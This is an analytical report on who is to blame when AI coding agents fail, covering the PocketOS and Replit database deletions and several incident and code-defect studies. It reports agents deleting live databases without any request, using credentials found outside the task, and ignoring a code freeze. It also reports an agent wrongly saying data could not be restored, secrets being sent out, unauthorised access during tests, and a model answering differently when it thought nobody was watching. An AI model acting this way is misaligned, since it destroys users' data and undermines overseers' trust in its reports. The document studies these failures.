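The note and Amazon's reply may both be accurate, because they cover different periods and use different terms. Amazon was describing the outages that the meeting reviewed, which took place within about a week. The note described a trend over several months, going back to the third quarter of 2025 according to Roytburg. "AI-written code" is also a narrower category than "AI-assisted changes". An engineer who changes a setting by hand because a chatbot recommended it has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code.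 The one incident that Amazon acknowledges could be of this kind. Neither document gives the number of AI-assisted incidents since the previous summer.

Amazon's account of the wiki incident includes at least four contributing factors. The wiki was out of date, which is a latent condition and the organisation's responsibility. The tool gave bad advice based on the wiki, and the engineer followed that advice. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake have "broader impact than it should have", so some deployment control was missing or too weak.

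Despite this, Amazon says that the cause was "unrelated to AI". That would be reasonable if the engineer would otherwise have opened the same wiki page and made the same mistake. But a person who opens an old page may notice its date or a colleague's comment that the procedure has changed. If the tool presented the content as current advice without those clues, it made a difference. It is also unclear from the word "inferred" whether the page itself was wrong or the tool drew a conclusion that the page did not support. Only the second would clearly be a model failure, because a model that accurately repeats a bad source has not been given adequate information. If the product had removed the page's date before the model saw the text, the harness would be at fault.

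Some Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that, because of job cuts, their units were dealing with more incidents each day that needed a rapid response. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate roles in January, after about 14,000 the previous October. It disputes that the cuts led to more outages. The cuts came at about the same time as heavier use of AI, so a rise in incidents over those months could not by itself show which was responsible. Each could also have worsened the effects of the other.

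### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software lets car rental businesses manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

The two detailed accounts both come from interested parties. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), which Railway published. Both authors reproduce the same delete command and say that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

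In Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when it found that some credentials did not match. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to tell Railway to delete the volume, or storage unit, that held the live data, which took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, because the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware (2026) also reports.

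The case for a model failure is stronger in the deletion than in either of the Amazon incidents. Crane says that the project's rules prohibited destructive actions. Even if the agent had good reason to believe that the volume held only practice data, it used a credential meant for something else to delete the volume, which nobody had asked it to do. A competent contractor would have stopped and asked. The instructions and the full session log could still weaken this conclusion, for example if a project file contained an instruction to recreate volumes whenever credentials failed.

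Cursor, which makes the harness, may share responsibility. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying live environments, but they did not stop this one. If the guardrails were on and should have blocked the command, the harness failed. If PocketOS had switched them off, it had weakened its own safeguard. The guardrails may also never have covered requests to an outside service, in which case the product worked as built but protected its users less than they might have assumed.

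Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services. He says Railway didn't warn him that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project and that this one had the widest access available. But he concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

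Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. He describes limits on where an ordinary token works, but none on what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's web addresses would have had to work on the live project, so it might have been able to delete the live volume too. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion but couldn't have done the job Crane wanted it for. PocketOS, for its part, had left the token in a file the agent could read.

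Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, the interface for software, deleted volumes immediately and without confirmation. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. A delay is probably a better safeguard here than a simple confirmation, because an agent trying to finish a task can also type the volume's name into a confirmation box. Crane similarly asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself.

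The backups that PocketOS could see were stored in the same volume as the data and disappeared with it. Crane found a sentence in Railway's documentation that warned of this. Railway also kept separate off-site backups for disasters, and Abdelwahab says it does so whether or not a customer sets up backups. But Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The off-site copies prevented permanent loss but did not help the rental businesses that Saturday.

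The four conditions did not all contribute to the same outcome, as changing one at a time would show.

| Condition | Who could have changed it | Likely result if only this had been different |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume without a request | Anthropic, through training; Cursor, through its guardrails | No deletion |
| The agent could read a token that allowed deletion | PocketOS, by storing it elsewhere; Railway, by limiting tokens to particular operations | No deletion, unless the agent found another credential |
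| The API deleted immediately | Railway | An interruption, ended by cancelling the deletion |
| The accessible backups were in the same volume | Railway; PocketOS, by keeping its own recent copy elsewhere | An interruption, ended by restoring recent data |

The deletion of the database depended on the agent's action and the token. The long weekend without records, when customers arrived to find no bookings, depended on both of these and also on the immediate delete call and the location of the backups. The causes of the deletion are therefore only some of the causes of the missing bookings.

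Crane sums up the incident as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and defers the question of the model's responsibility. His summary omits what PocketOS could have done. Abdelwahab admits several weaknesses in Railway's product but also emphasises the agent's poor grasp of what it was doing. Each author covers other people's mistakes more thoroughly than his own side's, though neither account is dishonest.

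### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented the reply as a written confession and as proof that the agent knew the rules and ignored them.

A language model writes text that fits the conversation so far. By the time Crane asked, the conversation contained the project's rules, the delete command and a question that implied something had gone badly wrong. An apology that lists broken rules is a natural continuation whatever led to the deletion. The agent could reread the session, but that would not give it a reliable memory of what produced its earlier choice.

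Anthropic has had the same problem with its own models. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents during its tests, the company wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". When researchers later asked one of the models follow-up questions, its answers were inconsistent. It was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the response. If a model's answers depend on how it is asked, a single answer to an upset customer is not enough to establish why an agent acted.

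Parts of the confession are still useful as leads. The agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything and that it had not read Railway's documentation first. An investigator can check both statements against the log and then rely on the log as evidence. The agent also quoted the rule it claimed to have broken, which prohibited destructive git commands without an explicit request. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The rule's intent obviously covered the deletion, but the agent overstated how clearly the written instructions prohibited it.

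The agent's claim that it took the volume for practice data matters most for blame and is the hardest to check. If the claim is true, the agent made a careless mistake about what the command would affect, but if it saw signs that the data was live and carried on, its behaviour was considerably worse. The confession supports the first version, but the agent would probably write something similar in either case.

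### Incidents in which someone accepted fault

Not every company or user blames someone else. An early and widely discussed case involved Replit, which sells an agent that builds applications from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor trying out the agent, wrote on social media that it had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to make no changes. He also wrote that the agent had reported that the data could not be restored, but when he tried the rollback himself, it worked.

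Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit was automatically separating the development database from the live one, so that an agent working on an application could not reach the data of the application's users. The company was also working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making any. Before these changes, Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, so it worked only if the model followed it.

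On Lemkin's account, this was a model failure because the model disregarded a clear instruction, but the product also lacked a barrier that Replit could have built. Replit's changes mainly addressed the missing barrier. They were worth making because they would protect users from careless mistakes by a model or a person, but for the same reason they are little evidence of how often the model made such mistakes. The incident is also a poor guide to current agents, since both the models and the products around them have changed a lot since mid-2025.

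The engineer Alexey Grigorev blamed himself for a similar incident. Nolan reports that he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real resources from those that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", because letting it both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

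In both Grigorev's case and Crane's, an agent with access to a live system destroyed a database, and the cloud provider recovered the data. But Crane mostly blamed his vendors, while Grigorev mostly blamed his own working habits. This is partly because the facts differed. Grigorev's faulty setup misled the tool, whereas Crane's agent went looking for a credential it had not been given. The two men's aims may also have played a part, since Grigorev wanted other developers to learn from his mistakes, while Crane had a business to rescue and had already contacted lawyers. Knowing only whom each man blamed would therefore tell a reader little about how the two tools had behaved.

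Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded in its September 2026 assessment that a misconfiguration had made them possible and that the models had also behaved recklessly. Companies rarely publish findings that fault both their own arrangements and their own models.

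## What do studies of many incidents show about where failures begin?

In the disputed incidents at Amazon and PocketOS, outsiders lacked details that might have settled the cause. Some researchers have instead collected hundreds or thousands of failures and sorted them by cause. Their results look contradictory. In one study of coding tools, the model's behaviour accounts for a tenth of the bugs, while in another, most of the listed causes describe something the model did. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their cases and from their rules for which causes could be recorded and how to choose among them.

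### Two samples of the same complaints

The study by Al Hasan and Biswas and the one by Zhang and colleagues both used GitHub issues, which are public reports in which users describe problems with software. Both relied heavily on issues about Claude Code, and the periods they covered partly overlap.

Zhang and colleagues assigned one root cause to each of 3,864 bugs and put 385 of them (10.0%) under "AI Logic & Behavior", which includes ignored instructions, wrong output and invented features. For Claude Code alone, the share was just under 7%.

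Al Hasan and Biswas could assign several contributing factors to each of their 547 incidents. The most common, at 44.6%, was "instruction prioritization failure", in which the agent fails to follow a user's constraint while pursuing the main task. The others were careless handling of security-critical files (25.8%), incorrect assumptions about the system's state (24.9%), wrongly configured tools (24.5%), shortcuts that hide an error without fixing it (22.3%), loss of relevant context (19.2%) and needless safety refusals or interventions (2.7%). Zhang and colleagues put only 3.8% of their bugs in a similar category, for instructions that the model did not follow.

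The two teams filtered the complaints in nearly opposite ways. Al Hasan and Biswas began with 19 systems and dropped six frameworks because tool-level and usage problems, such as interface bugs and errors in users' local environments, dominated their issue trackers. They collected 16,586 issues from the other 13 and used votes from three language models to narrow these to 789 relevant ones. Three people then read the 789 and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no operational impact, which left the 547.

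Zhang and colleagues started with 6,051 closed issues that carried a bug label, then removed duplicates, obsolete reports, users' own mistakes and most one-off model errors. Leaving out open issues may have excluded complaints about the model more often than other complaints, since a vendor can fix a broken menu and close the issue, but cannot so easily fix a model's tendency to ignore instructions.

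An invented example shows how much such filters can change the result. Suppose users file 300 complaints about mistakes by the model, 500 about bugs in the harness and 200 about their own settings. One team keeps all the model's mistakes and the 100 harness bugs that did serious damage, and finds that the model caused 75% of failures. Another keeps all the harness bugs and the 50 model mistakes that occur consistently, and finds that the model caused 9%. Both teams counted correctly, but both left out the 200 complaints about settings.

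Al Hasan and Biswas wanted to know what harm agents do in ordinary use, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to find engineering defects in the tools. Their filters suited these purposes, but neither percentage measures the model's share of all failures.

Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate model faults from harness faults in a sample of 15 incidents. They drew the sample from the three most common factors, all of which sound like faults in the model, but attributed six incidents to the harness and nine to the model. They call the result preliminary, and with so few cases, the model's true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36% and 80%. So a label such as "instruction prioritization failure" describes what the agent did, but the cause may still lie in the harness.

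### Who reports a failure, and when

People who file an issue with a toolmaker usually suspect the tool already. A hospital that finds its own reviewer approved a change without reading it has no reason to tell Anthropic or GitHub. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that public issues probably under-represent companies' internal deployments and the incidents they resolve privately.

Chat logs avoid part of this problem, because developers produce them whether or not anything goes wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 repositories. Some developers had published their chat histories, and others had agreed to public logging. A language model identified 29,896 possible breakdowns in the sessions, and a second pass discarded those that lacked evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked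 200 of those and accepted 93%.

The failures in the logs were much milder than those in the issue trackers. In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust, and the agent did damage that was hard to reverse in just 11 episodes. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 incidents as high or critical in severity. The two severity scales differ, but the gap is probably mainly because developers correct small mistakes in the chat and file public issues about serious ones.

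However, Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer visibly objected. Their count therefore misses errors that developers quietly corrected and errors they didn't notice. The unnoticed errors matter more for critical systems, because the session that produced an escaped defect may contain no complaint.

News reports and company postmortems tend to cover another kind of case. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They had to correct 76 records. Two others conflicted with their sources. One of these was based on a headline that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

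Of the incidents they could verify, Wang and colleagues kept 199 in which an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm. They needed this condition because they planned to rebuild incidents and see whether other agents would make the same choice. Their catalogue therefore cannot show how often failures happen without a harmful choice by an agent.

The catalogue's mix of sources also affects its totals. In 82 of the 199 incidents, the recorded root cause is an untrusted instruction, typically one an attacker hid in text the agent would read. Most of these 82 incidents were demonstrations by security researchers. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker, and only two involved hidden instructions of this kind.

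"Unchecked authority", by contrast, accounts for a larger share of the incidents with real-world harm (21 of 72, or 29%) than of all incidents (27 of 199, or 14%). Wang and colleagues use this term for consequential actions that a person doing the same job would need approval to take, or could take only within tighter limits. The 29% figure is more relevant to a hospital worried about ordinary accidents.

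None of these collections shows which tasks are riskiest. More than 65% of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents arose in bug fixing or in setup and configuration, but they do not know how many such tasks went well. Tang and colleagues found that violated constraints made up a growing share of episodes over time, but the number of episodes per developer message fell, so agents did not necessarily violate constraints more often.

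### Causes that coders had no way to record

Tang and colleagues attributed 36.49% of episodes to "instruction-following failure", their most common cause. This is a residual category rather than a diagnosis of the model. Coders used it when the agent did not follow a clear instruction and they found no more specific reason in the log, such as lost context or an ambiguous request. In another 26.85% of episodes, the coders could not determine the cause. That share rises to about half among episodes in which the agent wrote faulty code, because the conversation often does not include the files or test results that would explain the mistake.

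The only cause in their list that begins with the developer is an underspecified instruction, at 15.36%. The list has no category for a missing test, a hurried review or an overly broad permission, so the coders could not have recorded one of these as a cause even if the chat mentioned it.

For example, in one of their published cases, an agent repeatedly changed the configuration of a directory of user accounts and, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data. This was coded as an instruction-following failure, but the published excerpt contains no earlier instruction to leave the directory alone, only the developer's angry complaints after the damage. According to the accompanying description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible. That may be a fair criticism of the agent's second attempt. For the first, an investigator would also want to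 know what the agent had been told, whether anyone had to approve such changes and whether the developer had a backup.

Al Hasan and Biswas's seven factors do not include the deploying organisation either. In one of their cases, a user asked an agent to find out why a service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, found secrets in a settings file and sent them out in a request. They use the case as an example of an agent failing to recognise what is security-critical. The agent did behave badly, but someone had also left the secrets where it could read them, as PocketOS had with its token.

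In another case, an agent relied on project notes that were eight days old and proposed deleting a working login system. Al Hasan and Biswas treat this as a false belief caused by a failure to retrieve the current state. The outdated notes could equally count as a latent condition in the project, but their list has no category for that.

Zhang and colleagues put 15.9% of their bugs in a category called "Configuration & Setup". Much of this category is the toolmaker's responsibility rather than the customer's, because the researchers had already removed issues that they traced to users' own configuration errors. The remaining bugs include failed installations and documentation that led users to set up the tool incorrectly.

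"Unchecked authority" comes closest to organisational failure, but the two do not match exactly. The customer might have been responsible for requiring the missing confirmation, or the vendor for building it. Wang and colleagues also gave each incident only one root cause, so the 27 cases leave out many in which the agent had too much authority.

### One cause or several

When a report named more than one cause, Wang and colleagues recorded the one closest to the agent's decision. Under this rule, they would label an agent's deletion of the wrong database "wrong target", even if its task was unclear. They gave this label to the destruction of the DataTalks.Club course platform, which Alexey Grigorev blamed on his own setup and his over-reliance on the agent. His explanation and their label are compatible, but a count of the labels would show only the agent's mistake.

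*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) divides the control of AI agents into four layers: controls on a single agent, controls on groups of interacting agents, human supervision, and the engineering work of releasing and monitoring agents. It covers 62 incidents from public databases, vendors' postmortems and researchers' disclosures. It records the causes of each incident as one primary layer and, where appropriate, secondary ones.

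Telukunta and colleagues chose as primary the first layer, in that order, that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked correctly. The single-agent layer was primary in 52 incidents, or 84%. That layer includes limited permissions, spending caps and switches that cut off a misbehaving agent, which usually belong to the harness or the organisation's configuration, so the 84% is not a count of model failures. Telukunta and colleagues also point out that their rule pushes cases towards the first layer. Even most breakdowns of human oversight are counted there, because a narrower permission would have contained them too.

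At least one secondary layer was present in 51 of the 62 incidents, or 82%. Counting both primary and secondary layers, human supervision played a part in 69% of incidents and engineering operations in 79%. The same incidents could therefore support a headline that most failures begin with the individual agent, or one that most involve poor engineering operations.

The 82% fits Cook's argument that failures in well-defended systems need several contributors, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because recording a secondary layer for a failure does not show that the organisation could reasonably have had the missing safeguard. Telukunta and colleagues were also testing a framework they had designed themselves. In their favour, they reported fewer failures with a primary cause in the second or third layer than they had expected.

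### One incident, opposite verdicts

Suppose a developer at a hospital asks a coding agent to remove invented patients from the training copy of the appointment system, and to work only on that copy. Months earlier, an administrator had saved the password for the live database in a shared settings file and turned off the agent's approval prompts because staff found them annoying. The agent uses the password to connect to the live database and deletes 300 real appointments. The developer complains in the chat, then files an issue on GitHub.

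One research team records the departure from good practice that came closest to the harm. The agent worked on the live database despite a clear instruction, and this was the last departure before the harm, so the team records a model failure. Another team records the earliest departure without which the harm would not have happened. That was when the administrator left the password in the shared file, so this team records an organisational failure. Both departures pass the but-for test. If the teams coded 100 incidents like this one, the first would attribute all of them to models and the second to organisations.

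The rules in the five studies would also produce different records of the incident.

| Study | Probable record | Where a reader would place the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A destructive operation, with a dropped constraint and carelessness about security as factors | The model |
| Tang and colleagues | An instruction-following failure | The model |
| Zhang and colleagues | None, if they judged it a one-off model error or a customer's configuration mistake | Nowhere |
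| Wang and colleagues | Wrong target | The agent |
| Telukunta and colleagues | Single-agent controls as primary, with supervision and engineering operations as secondary | Several places |

If the request had instead said only "remove the invented patients", and nothing the agent could see indicated which database to use, the case for a model failure would be much weaker, because the agent would have lacked adequate information. Tang and colleagues' coders would probably switch to "underspecified instruction". Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the label would still be "wrong target". That label accurately identifies the mistaken action in both versions, but it does not depend on whether the agent had the information to avoid it.

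### How far coders agree

Even with a fixed rule, coders can read the same case differently. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Not all published kappa figures measure agreement about causes.

Al Hasan and Biswas trained two annotators on 100 issues, then compared the annotators' labels for 30 and 39 further issues with the first author's. They report kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. Such high values show that the annotators had learned to apply the scheme as its main designer did, but not that the scheme includes the right causes or that a public complaint contains enough evidence to identify them. Zhang and colleagues' kappa of 0.82 measures agreement on which issues to include, not on the root causes they assigned afterwards.

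In studies that measured agreement on several questions, coders tended to agree less about causes than about visible facts. Tang and colleagues' two human coders agreed 92% of the time on whether the developer and agent had visibly resolved an episode, but only 65% of the time on its cause. These are raw percentages, without the correction for chance agreement that a kappa includes. The language model that coded the full set matched the humans' reconciled answer on cause in 72% of a sample of 100.

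Wang and colleagues also used language models as coders, with a third model to settle disagreements. Agreement between the coders (kappa) was 0.88 on whether there was an attacker, but 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm. Answers to the second question helped determine which incidents entered the catalogue, and that question is close to the one vendors and customers argue about.

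One of the paper's authors checked 30 incidents and agreed with every root cause. But when a model coded the 72 real-world incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, it chose a different root cause for 17. The original coding attributed 23 incidents to "wrong target" and 21 to "unchecked authority", so that much disagreement could easily reverse their order.

Telukunta and colleagues found a kappa of 0.83 between two differently worded prompts given to the same model, and 0.643 between that model and one from another company. The first author then settled the disagreements, which brought in 13 incidents that the original process had excluded. Adding a second coder therefore made a large difference to a collection of 62 incidents.

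Agents often disregard what users tell them, and this is the finding that holds up best across these differences. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded a violated constraint or instruction in 40.4% of incidents, and Tang and colleagues recorded a violated constraint in 38.33% of episodes. Both samples depend on users' complaints, so the percentages do not measure how often agents do this overall. But one sample came from public issues and the other from everyday sessions, and instructions quoted in the logs support many of the cases. A vendor could not reasonably attribute all of these violations to poor customer processes.

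### Rebuilding incidents to test the recorded cause

Besides labelling incidents, Wang and colleagues built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents and ran five recent models on them. Nearly all the replications had a control version without the hazard blamed in the original report. For the Replit incident, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the same database as the live application, so running the tests wiped live records. In the control, the tests used a temporary database.

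The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. The control rate is low partly by design, since the researchers built the controls so that even a reckless agent should do no harm. The results confirm that the hazard was necessary for the harm in these replications but usually not sufficient, because the models avoided the harm in at least two-thirds of the sessions with the hazard.

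All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%.

The model can matter even when different models fail alike. Five models may all make the same mistake in a situation where a careful engineer would have avoided it. The result of the substitution test therefore depends on what replaces the model. Using another of these models would often have changed nothing, but a competent person might have prevented the harm.

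The 2% also covers only those five models. A newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five on the same set. Wang and colleagues also gave older or weaker models the 51 replications in which none of the five had caused harm. With the setup unchanged, those models reproduced the reported harm in 23 of them. In those 23, using a better model was enough to avoid the harm, even though the hazard remained.

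## What defects do models put into code, and would ordinary checks catch them?

Collections of incidents start from harm that somebody noticed, but researchers can also look for defects in the code itself, whether or not anything went wrong. They examine programs that they asked models to write or that models wrote for real use. This shows what kinds of mistakes models make and, for some kinds, whether an ordinary check would have caught them.

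Knowing whether ordinary checks would have caught a defect helps to show where a failure began. If a standard check would have found it, the organisation either did not run the check or did not act on the result. That points to the process, even though the model made the mistake, because the check exists to catch such mistakes. If the defect passed checks that a competent organisation would have considered sufficient, the evidence points to the model or the specification it worked from.

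*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) covers 86,726 errors made by seven models in four programming languages. All of the errors appeared when the researchers compiled or ran the code. Most organisations run a program before they release it, so errors like these should rarely reach users.

### Code that does not fit the rest of the project

Other defects are harder to see because each piece of code looks correct by itself. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) studies "structural failures", in which new code conflicts with something elsewhere in the project. For example, the new code may rely on a package that does not exist, or add a web page without the login check that protects all similar pages.

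They took 60 tasks from ten open-source projects in Python and TypeScript. Thirty tasks involved a single file, 20 involved several, and ten were "cross-cutting", meaning that they affected different layers of the program, such as its configuration and its data formats. Two models, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), made 336 attempts at these tasks, with varying amounts of information about the project. Mothukuri and Parizi then searched the results with detectors they had built for structural failures, and compared the detectors with four ordinary checks:

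- type checking, which looks for mismatches such as text where a number belongs
- running tests
- security scanning
- searching for suspicious patterns in the text of the code

The detectors found 67 structural failures. Type checking caught two of them, and the other 65 (97%) passed all four checks.

The 97% covers only failures that Mothukuri and Parizi's detectors found, and they designed most of the detectors for problems that existing tools cover poorly, so it is not the share of all models' defects that ordinary checks miss. A wrong calculation that a test caught, for example, would not appear in their figures. They also did not install the packages that the program needs, a routine step that they say would have caught up to three more failures. They confirmed 20 of the 67 failures by hand. For the other 47, they relied mainly on refining the detectors until they had removed all known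 false alarms, which is weaker evidence.

Cross-cutting tasks had the highest incidence of failures, at 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for single-file tasks and 13.4% for tasks with several files. These percentages are almost certainly failures per 100 attempts, not the share of attempts that failed. They match 25 failures in 56 attempts, 27 in 168 and 15 in 112, which add up to the totals of 67 failures and 336 attempts, and only 42 attempts (12.5%) contained any failure. Cross-cutting tasks still produced about three times as many failures per attempt as the other tasks, but there were only ten of them, so a few difficult ones could explain much of the gap.

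Both models are now two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current tools. Mothukuri and Parizi also found 1,152 structural failures in 35 of 43 real projects built with AI tools. Some of these may not be defects, as the next example shows.

### One such defect, line by line

Suppose the hospital asks a model to make its dosing program download a list of maximum doses for children. The model writes this Python code:

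```python
import os
from hospital_network import download

def load_dose_limits():
    address = os.environ["DOSE_LIMITS_URL"]
    return download(address + "/children")
```

The first line gives the program access to the server's settings. The second brings in an existing download function from the hospital's software. The line starting with `def` names the new function. The next line looks up a setting called `DOSE_LIMITS_URL`, which should contain a web address. The square brackets make Python raise an error if that setting doesn't exist. The last line adds "/children" to the address and downloads the list.

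Each of these lines is correct, but the model invented the setting's name and did not add it to the project's configuration files, so the people who install the program do not know they have to create the setting.

The type checker accepts the code because a setting, if it exists, is always text. The tests may pass because developers often supply a made-up address to keep tests from depending on the network. The code contains nothing a security scanner would flag. But on the live server, the lookup fails. If another part of the program catches the error and carries on, the program will calculate doses without its maximum-dose check.

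Mothukuri and Parizi describe a real web application with the same problem. Its code used four settings, including the address of its database, that did not appear in any of the project's configuration files. The application passed strict type checking and a security scan. They conclude that all four settings would be missing when the application ran, but their detector could check only the project's own files. Developers often enter such settings directly on the hosting service, partly to keep passwords out of public code, so the application may have worked.

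The hospital could settle the matter by starting the program on a test server with the same settings as the live one, a common step before a release. If the hospital had skipped that step, the defect would be evidence of a failure in its process, even though all four of the study's checks missed it.

### Repairs that failed their tests

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes that tests did catch. The researchers used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, each with the developers' own solution and tests. Three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5) attempted every task three times. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed, and the researchers read the logs to find out why.

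The largest group, 90 failures, came from incomplete or badly chosen solutions, usually in the right part of the code. In 71, the model misunderstood the problem, and in 27 of these it followed a misleading hint in the issue or an old comment in the code. Only 17 failures came from not finding all the places that needed changing, and four came from misusing tools.

One of those 17 closely resembles the hospital's missing conversion. To resolve an issue in Django, a framework for building websites, the models had to add a new option to every type of database constraint. They added it to the main group but missed a constraint kept in a separate folder for the PostgreSQL database system. Their code worked with the default database but broke with PostgreSQL.

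In 40 of the 243 failures, or about one in six, Jiang and colleagues judged that the model's solution was sound and the test was too strict. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro passed an option to Python as two pieces of text where the test expected one, although both forms work. Excluding these cases leaves 203 failures, or about 23% of attempts.

The tests caught all 203 because the study counted an attempt as a failure only if it failed a test, which excluded wrong solutions that passed. The developers had also written the key tests for each issue to go with their own solution, so a company that had just received the bug report would not have had them. Some models passed a test they had written themselves but failed the developers' tests. The study therefore gives a good picture of what these models got wrong, but not of how many mistakes an ordinary company would have caught.

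### Vulnerabilities in applications that AI wrote almost entirely

Vibe coding means describing a program in everyday language and leaving nearly all the programming to an agent. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications built this way with the AI development tools Claude Code or Lovable. AI had written at least 90% of the code in each. The researchers audited a random sample of 200 that were publicly available online and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two-thirds of which they rated high or critical in severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability.

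More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) broke what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, which are requirements that a safe program needs to meet but the user did not state, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. Many of these can reasonably be counted as model failures. A request can be adequate without mentioning password protection, because a competent programmer would not need to be told.

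Other vulnerabilities are clearer signs of a lack of review. In one application, the login code contained a note to add password verification later. Nobody added it, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. A reviewer could have found this by reading the note or by trying a wrong password. In another application, the agent added a security check to new parts of the program but left 11 older entry points unprotected. Sending each one a request without a valid key would have exposed the problem.

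The 91% therefore applies to models working with very little human oversight. It doesn't measure how the same applications would have turned out with proper review, or how many vulnerabilities people would have put into similar programs.

The owners could probably have found many of these problems themselves. Deng and colleagues used AI auditors for the first search, which took about 128 hours of computing time for all 200 applications, or less than 40 minutes each. But after removing duplicates, the researchers still had to reject almost half of the auditors' 2,125 possible vulnerabilities as false alarms, and many of the owners may not have had the expertise to do that.

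The researchers also gave 70 of the original tasks to newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. With a short, non-expert request, the middle model in the family reproduced the original vulnerability in 25.7% of runs, and the strongest model did so in 26.2%. Asking the middle model for code that was "ready for production" reduced the rate to 11.0%, and adding security instructions to the harness reduced it to 11.9%. A more detailed technical request raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the request more literally and used less judgement. How people set up and instructed the agent made more difference than moving from the middle model to the strongest.

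### Would people have done better?

People also write defective code, so a high defect rate does not show that a model made things worse. A fair comparison needs people and models to do the same work. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) came close to this. They took 787,562 functions (small units of a program) that people had written for open-source projects, had three models write their own version of each from its short description, and ran standard scanners on both the human and model versions.

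The table gives the share of functions with at least one security warning.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The models did worse than people in Python and Java, though in Python the gap for Qwen2.5-Coder was tiny. The results in C were mixed. People's C code had the most high-severity warnings, with 13,565 compared to 5,941–11,491 for each of the models. Many of these concerned memory errors, a common hazard in C. Neither people nor the models were consistently better on general code quality either. In Python, for instance, the scanner flagged 55% of people's functions and 39% of the OpenAI model's.

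The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. The original programmers knew their projects, while the models were given only a brief description. The human code also came from published projects, where colleagues may have reviewed and corrected it, whereas nobody had corrected the models' code. But the models' functions were about half as long, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes.

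The models were also old or small. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and the small gpt-oss-20B for C. Improta and colleagues later tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. About a third of its solutions had security warnings, but the researchers had picked tasks especially likely to produce problems, so this is weak evidence about its everyday work.

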